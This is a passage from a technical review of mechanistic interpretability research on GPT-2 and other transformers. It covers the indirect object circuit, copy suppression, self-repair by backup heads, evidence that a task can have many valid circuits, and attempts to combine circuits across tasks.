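A good explanation should also predict when the model fails. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers note that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the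 circuit. They also do not fully explain the errors, because the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the original task. Other changes to the prompts raise the question of whether the model uses the same circuit at all.

### What the circuit leaves out

The largest gap in this account is the role of the MLP blocks. The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP blocks kept running in every test of it. Removing any single block after the first made little difference. Removing all of them except the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The later blocks must therefore do something necessary for the task, and several may be able to substitute for one another, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate what they do.

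Removing the first MLP block alone also makes the model prefer the wrong name, plausibly because this deprives the whole circuit of its input. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to convert the final vectors into logits. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that deleting the original token vectors from the residual stream just after the first MLP block slightly lowers the model's loss on web text. The block's output seems to replace them as the representation of each token that later heads read.

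Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not study the effect of layer normalisation. They did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads copy positions. The class names describe only what the heads do in this task. Other tasks use some of the same heads, and Kissane and colleagues, who inspected every head in GPT-2 small, estimated that at least 90 per cent have several unrelated roles.

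### Copy suppression

The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a high loss. McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function, which they call copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit.

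For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the task with Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it too. This makes the right answer less likely, but not by enough to change the model's prediction.

The weights support this account. The researchers calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 85 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also gave the head a query that predicts a given token, and for 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was that of the same token.

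They then restricted the head to these two steps, so that it could attend only to tokens the model was already predicting strongly and suppress only tokens it attended to. This preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output probabilities. Measured by the absolute change in loss, it preserved 45 per cent, so the head may do other things that matter less often. Removing the head's direct effect on the output was enough to change the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. It is still unclear why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggest that, besides hedging, they may correct naive copying by earlier heads.

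### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads in the last three layers now contributed much more, and head 10.7 began to push the output towards the right name. The researchers selected eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while others attend equally to both names or mainly to "John".

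Because of such self-repair, ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads contributed. Without the name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' combined contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads cause part of the recovery.

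An ordinary search can miss backup heads because they do little while the name movers work. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the name movers are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

Another part of the recovery comes from copy suppression. Suppose a name mover adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and a negative head subtracts 0.7 in response. If the name mover is removed, the negative head no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads.

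When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Most backup heads behaved almost the same when the name movers' output no longer contained the information that "Mary" is already a strong prediction, so they must respond to something else in that output. McDougall and colleagues did not identify what it is.

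The word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the heads respond to the signal all the time and that ablation merely reveals it. Instead of removing a component's signal completely, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution E of components further on:

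E = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the contribution when the signal is absent, and γ measures how the component responds to the signal. With a negative γ, the contribution grows steadily as the signal weakens. A component that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. In this circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a straight line, all with a negative γ. Gong and colleagues' results also show a gradual response, in which the backup heads contribute more as more of the name movers are removed, although they call these heads "dormant".

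Backup heads do not seem to be a separate kind of head either. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) saw them copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names in this task too. This suggests that the two classes can do the same job and differ mainly in which acts first.

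### Was dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. A model trained this way might learn not to depend on any single part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair does not require dropout, because they found it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without any dropout. They ablated entire attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP blocks also compensated by lowering the logit of the favoured token less than they normally do. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about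 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They included the Pythia models, which also had no dropout during training. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

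McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout might strengthen the effect, since GPT-2 was trained with it and Pythia was not. But Pythia also uses separate matrices for its input and output tokens, while GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in which each layer partly undoes the output of the one before it, without any ablation. The effect appeared in five of the seven model families they tested, all except GPT-2 and Phi, which both include dropout in their designs. It differs from self-repair, but it shows that later layers can learn to counteract earlier ones without dropout.

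Some self-repair is a side effect of layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a lower value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average, though they consider the figure rough. Normalisation matters less for the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, those heads' effects still grew about 80 per cent as much.

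None of this explains why training would produce heads that can replace one another, when no head goes missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor robustness much as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each improve a running guess at the next token, so a later head will do whatever an earlier one has left undone. Several layers could copy a name. But Rushing and Nanda also report that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, and that a circuit with S-inhibition heads is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

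## One task, many circuits

A second, quite different set of parts in GPT-2 small might meet the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality as well as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, which researchers usually call "the" indirect object circuit. GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to check them all, but an exhaustive search is possible in a network with only a few neurons.

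### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

Each of the 85 circuits also had many possible interpretations, 535.8 on average and about 45,500 in total. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activity. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activity above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Both gates fit, and the choice between them affects which gates fit the neurons after it.

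The researchers then reversed the procedure, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values, patched in those neurons' activity from other inputs, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. Patching is supposed to show whether each stage uses the previous stage's result, but here it could not single out one algorithm.

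When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

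XOR has only four possible inputs before noise, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language task adds constraints because there are many more prompts to get right, but a language model also has far more subgraphs to choose from. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think someone would have to show why. Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss a very different explanation for having one extra neuron.

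They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any of several explanations may do. An explanation has to meet a stricter standard if the aim is to find out which parts of the network carry out a task.

### Two edge sets with 4 per cent in common

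Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small on purpose. They used a form of mask learning with one adjustable number, lₑ, for each edge e. After finding one set of edges, R, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

loss = fidelity + λₛ · size + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

overlap = (1 / number of edges in the model) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R

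The function σ turns lₑ into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the search is to keep the edge. The λ factors set the weight of each penalty. The completeness term rewards sets whose removal breaks the model.

The search also required each set to work alone, with every other edge carrying zero. The researchers call such a standalone subgraph a "sheaf". For the indirect object task they found two, scored by how often the right name was more probable than the wrong one:

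| Edge set | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Of the 2,351 edges in at least one of the two sets, 96 are in both, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks and subtasks, involving grammar and Python documentation, the overlaps were between 5 and 11 per cent.

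The two sets look more alike when compared by component. They share 64 per cent of their heads and MLP blocks, but each uses about 70 per cent of all components, so even random selections of that size would overlap by more than half. The sets differ mainly in how their components connect.

Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5 per cent, about twelve times the overlap expected by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that such overlap can look like evidence for a stable mechanism when the search just did not cover the alternatives. The overlap does show that the search selects some edges more often than others.

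They then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 sets, which used 929 edges on average and were right 99.6 per cent of the time. Together the sets contained 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which were in all 20 sets. The researchers conclude that the sets do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone were enough for over 90 per cent accuracy.

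### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that such alternatives should exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to every score the model produces, so the effect of a set of edges is the sum of their contributions. There are so many possible sets that some must have nearly the same effect.

To make this precise, they divide the range of each score into steps of width δ, so that every possible result falls into one of a limited number of boxes. With s edges per set, contributions no larger than B, and D scores across all prompts, the number of boxes is at most

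K = (⌈2sB / δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more than K sets, at least two must fall into the same box, and their scores differ by no more than δ. If there are enough more, some pair in the same box also has few edges in common. Small differences in the scores do not change the model's answer as long as the best answer leads by a wide enough margin.

For example, there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges out of 40. If each edge contributes at most 1 to a score and the steps are 0.1, one score gives only 201 boxes, with an average of over 4 million sets in each. Three scores give 8.1 million boxes, with about 104 sets in each. Four scores give 1.6 billion boxes, which is more than the number of sets, so two sets no longer have to share a box.

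This limit matters in practice because every prompt adds at least one score. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. Even if δ is as large as the biggest single contribution, the condition holds for only about 20 scores. Prompts built from a few templates may produce such similar scores that many alternatives exist anyway, but the counting argument does not prove this.

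The assumption of fixed contributions is also doubtful, because it leaves out layer normalisation and conflicts with the self-repair seen in this task. The sets in the experiment remove over 95 per cent of the edges, far more than the small changes for which a linear approximation is plausible. Two sets in the same box agree with each other but not necessarily with the full model, and the proof assumes agreement with the full model separately. The proof makes it plausible that an already faithful circuit has alternatives, but it does not explain the ones in the experiment.

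### What a circuit does alone and in the model

A subgraph that can do a task alone may still do it in a way the intact model does not. The smallest set that Chen and colleagues found shows how this can happen. It has three edges that form a single chain:

input → first MLP block → value of head 10.7 → output

This chain alone chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the right answer. The chain probably succeeds through a shortcut that exists only because everything else is set to zero. Nothing feeds the head's query or key, so it cannot match tokens and should attend about equally to every position. It then lowers the logit of every name in the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

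Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. This is odd for a chain, because removing one edge already breaks it, so removing a second should make no further difference. The edges must also matter through other routes, or removing two of them must disrupt the rest of the model.

Removing all three edges from the sets found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When the researchers barred the three edges from the search itself, it found no set with an accuracy above 80 per cent. The search succeeded again when they used only prompts in which the right name comes first, or only prompts in which it comes second. They take this as further evidence that no edge is essential. But with a fixed order, a subgraph can always output the first name, or always the second, without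 detecting that one of them is repeated.

The results for sets A and B raise a similar doubt. Chen and colleagues say their sets differ from backup heads because all the sets are already active when the model runs normally. If A and B were two working routes, the model should still do the task using B after A is removed. Removing A leaves 93 per cent of B's edges in place, yet the model does worse than guessing. So B can do the task alone, but not when the rest of the model is running without A. Perhaps both sets depend on the few edges they share, or the zeros disrupt the edges that remain.

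The differences also appeared with patched values, so zeros are not their only cause. Changing only the order in which the search method ACDC visited heads within a layer produced different circuits. These circuits averaged 353 edges, and all of them shared 174.

With Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to edges that matter for the output in general rather than for this task. It could equally be that fewer subgraphs can match the model that closely. Either way, the number of circuits a task has depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce.

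### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to give the target, which is ordinary induction. In four conditions, they drew all the words in a prompt from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common, and in a fifth they mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

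At first the circuits seemed specialised. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1 per cent of the time on more common ones, but those found on more common words were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the circuits for rare words being larger.

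To find out whether the edges specific to a band do anything special, they added them to a core of edges found in all five conditions. They then measured

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means the edges help in every condition, and a value near 0 means they help only in the condition where the search found them. The measured values were between 0.81 and 0.97. In the largest model, edges supposedly specific to one condition raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and 73.3 on the others. Only 1 to 2 per cent of such edges appeared in all three runs, so most seem to be accidents of the search.

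The strict core alone was often too small, reaching only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. A broader core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core did contain most of the previous-token and induction heads.

In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, again in the models above 70 million parameters. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

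These results would mean little if the tests could never detect a real difference. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies a token from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt's earlier pairings and uses a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the table, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The same tests clearly separated the circuits for the two rules:

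| | Frequency bands | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The pattern was similar on subject-verb agreement, although in one of the five models circuits had a small advantage of 1.9 percentage points when tested on their own band.

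Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation in edges to redundancy. When several edges can each do the same job, ACDC removes one and then finds the others necessary. A small difference in the prompts can change which one it removes first. They distinguish this from the model having several independent pathways, a possibility their evidence neither establishes nor rules out.

The study therefore only partly answers Chen and colleagues. Both reject the idea that one extracted circuit is the only possible one. But copying has a single known mechanism, while the indirect object task offers several cues, such as the order of the names and how often each occurs, so different edge sets for that task could rely on different cues. The two studies also use different criteria for a circuit. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the copying circuits fell to near-chance accuracy when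 zeros replaced the patched values, so they would not count as standalone subgraphs.

### Edges that the search did not choose

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits, the source-level test, makes them look much better than they are. Suppose a search keeps one edge from head X to head Y and rejects X's 200 other outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps only the chosen edge, but a source-level test keeps all 201 because X is the source of a chosen edge. The 200 rejected edges can then carry much of the information needed for the task.

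For the strict core of the copying circuits, this difference inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was only about 12 per cent at the edge level but about 97 per cent at the source level. A researcher who used only the source-level score would conclude that the core was almost the whole mechanism.

Source-level testing also can't distinguish between two circuits that use different outgoing edges from the same heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies test whole components in this way. Those studies can still support claims about which components matter, but not about which connections do.

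### Changing the prompts

A circuit can also score well for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model works. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head circuit on prompts that repeat both names, a kind that Wang and colleagues had tried only on the full model. A method that discards repeated names should fail here. They also tried prompts with "Mary" three times:

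| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, but the circuit's performance barely dropped. On the last kind of prompt, the circuit favoured "Mary" more than twice as strongly as the model it was meant to explain.

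The ablation caused this. In the original task, only the second "John" needed a path to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes no such path for a second "Mary". Testing the circuit replaces everything outside it with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads can then only steer attention away from "John", which happens to give the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the circuit it mostly attends to "John".

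They then searched for the circuit again on the new prompts. The circuits they found used all 26 of the original heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus 10 edges for each extra "Mary", and recovered a little under 80 per cent of the model's logit difference. So the heads generalised better than the published circuit did. The model also did better when "Mary" came first, and the researchers traced this partly to previous-token head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name appears first.

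Other studies, which Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, also found that the indirect object circuit depends on the prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that it can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs even when it performs well on average. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits fall into families according to the prompts' wording. The same name-mover head could carry different internal signals in different families while still playing its usual role. They did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so it is unclear how much the differences affect the model's answer. For copying, at least, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that differences between circuits mattered very little.

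### Changing the analysis

Researchers have to choose how to ablate, which corrupted prompts to use, and how to score the result. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the researcher's method. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary, and many published circuits fail strict versions of such tests.

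*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of these choices together for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published software. The aim was to assess whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, where two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold for its score. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many parts are involved.

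Two randomly chosen analyses led to different conclusions 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common conclusion (41.1 per cent) was that the behaviour depends on many parts, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5 per cent) was that it depends on few parts, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges.

Much of this comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they emphasised, the statements still differed 27.1 per cent of the time. Random sets of edges differed 38.2 per cent of the time on the same comparison, so the circuits contain some information about the model, though less than an auditor would want. Using the same scoring metric throughout, the choice that most affected the statements, lowered the original figure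 only to 59.4 per cent.

Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This result is a weaker reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues than it looks. Their circuits in the four larger models all kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, but a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges and were right about half the time. Circuits that small hardly do the task, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. Nearly every circuit passed one lenient metric, and those circuits made up more than half of the total. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time. They mostly succeeded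 on the same prompts because they rarely failed, but their few errors were on different prompts.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to run the search several times. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on fresh prompts, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most runs select. In their copying task, combining runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This takes considerable computing time, about 736 GPU hours for their 75 circuits.

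They also recommend scoring the exact edges the search selected, and testing every circuit on every condition before claiming that two circuits work differently. This transfer test would have shown that the specialisation by word frequency was only apparent. It would also reveal a circuit that depends on a fixed order of names, if the test includes the other order.

Mahale proposes that researchers state in advance which settings they consider defensible and report what share of those settings supports the same conclusion. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the analyses would have to agree. For the indirect object circuits, 41.1 per cent agreed.

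Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the prompts. They run an ordinary search many times, each time deleting examples at random with probability p. A component is certified as part of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and certified as outside if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. The number of changes the certificate can withstand is

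r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A change counts if it adds, removes or replaces one example.

A changed example can affect only the runs that keep it. Suppose p and τ are both 0.9, which gives r = 4. The chance that a run deletes all four changed examples is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so at most 34 per cent of runs can come out differently. A component that appeared in over 90 per cent of runs will therefore still appear in over half of them after the change. Researchers estimate these shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

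Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, using tasks that included the indirect object task and the one about years. On GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80 per cent fewer edges than ordinary ones, with the same or higher accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones. Some of the unstable parts that the method discards therefore seem to fit only the original examples.

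The guarantee covers changes to a few examples when the search method and its settings stay fixed. Another method could still find a second certified circuit, and every run could still find the same shortcut. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the random seed that selected the prompts made almost no difference to the final statements.

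## Parts shared between tasks, and attempts to add circuits together

One task can have many circuits, and one part of a model can belong to the circuits of many tasks. If a model used separate parts for every task, a complete list of its circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. If it used a small set of parts for many tasks, researchers could study each part once and then work out how the model combines them for a new task.

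### A circuit for names that also finds colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect object task with a task called Coloured Objects. A typical Coloured Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does badly at Coloured Objects, so the paper uses GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads.

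They first looked for the indirect object circuit in the larger model and found the same classes of head as in the smaller one. But the larger model's only negative name mover attends to the repeated name, so it helps the model by making the wrong answer less likely.

The colour circuit begins in the same way, with duplicate-token and induction heads that find the earlier mention of "pencil". Heads that the researchers call content gatherers then carry information about the object from the question to the last position. Finally, mover heads attend to the listed colours and copy one. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give.

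The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78 per cent) are in both. Only the indirect object circuit uses the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the colour circuit uses the three content gatherers. The repeated word determines which positions the mover heads should avoid in the indirect object task and which they should attend to in the colour task.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The three S-inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so did not help. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, much as they attend to the repeated name in the other task. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model still got right every example it had answered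 correctly before.

The researchers had to tell the heads which colours were wrong, so this method cannot improve the model on questions with unknown answers. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but that is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing only the three S-inhibition heads gave better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads in later layers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

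Some pairs of circuits overlap less. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for continuing a range of years were also in the indirect object circuit. For a task about capital cities, 4 of 16 were, all of them mover heads. The overlap between the name and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the heads in GPT-2 XL worked as mover heads in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more possible paths, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. Tigges and colleagues had seen something similar during training, when roles persisted even as the heads performing them changed.

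### Combining circuits by union

The union of two circuits contains every part in either one. If circuits were self-contained building blocks, the union of two should be able to do both of their tasks, and perhaps a task that needs both circuits.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this on a transformer with 58 million parameters that they had trained on ten operations on strings of symbols. They found a circuit for each operation by learning a mask over individual neurons. Six of the operations take a single string:

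| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

Some unions could do a task that neither circuit could do well alone, but others lost an ability that one of the circuits had:

| Union | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
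| repeat and reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap and reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap and repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap and reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap and repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse and echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The losses show that the circuits interfere with each other, but the gains are harder to interpret. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit's neurons shift the activity of the first towards some other task that the full model can do. Some of the improvement could also come from having more neurons, whatever they do, because any union restores more of the full model than either circuit alone, and the full model gets echo right 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding an equal number of random neurons in place of the second circuit would help to test this.

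The copy circuit shows some signs of being a building block shared between tasks. It is the smallest of the ten circuits and lies largely inside the others, and the echo, repeat and swap circuits can all copy. But a circuit can also seem to do another task just because the two tasks have similar answers. On swap, the copy circuit scored 0.64 against the full model, where 1 means identical outputs, but it scored only 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap require different symbols.

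Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because a problem such as (61 − 45) × 45 consists of two simpler ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, formed the union of a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division. They compared it with a "compositional" circuit, which they found by searching on the two-step problems themselves:

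| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 edges | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and compositional | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union resembles the compositional circuit more than the single-operation circuits resemble one another. But even the circuits for addition and number sequences share 42 of their top 100 edges, so much of the similarity is not specific to the two-step task. The comparison also does not show how closely either half of the union alone would match the compositional circuit.

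The researchers then used both circuits to guide fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. They based their method on LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They gave larger matrices to the five layers in which the circuit's edges had changed most. Accuracy on two-step problems was 67.2 per cent when they chose the layers with the compositional circuit, 65.5 per cent with the union, and 62.3 per cent when they chose five layers at random. The union is therefore a fairly good guide to which layers matter, but this experiment did not test whether the union can solve a two-step problem by itself.

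### Thirty-nine speech circuits in one model

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) combined many more circuits. They found 39 circuits in HuBERT, a transformer trained on recorded speech. There is one circuit for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, and each only detects whether its sound occurs in a syllable.

Plain unions did much worse than running the circuits separately. One reason was that some circuits keep 2 or 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the larger circuit dominates. To balance them, the researchers multiply circuit i's mask in each weight matrix by

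σᵢ = t / dᵢ

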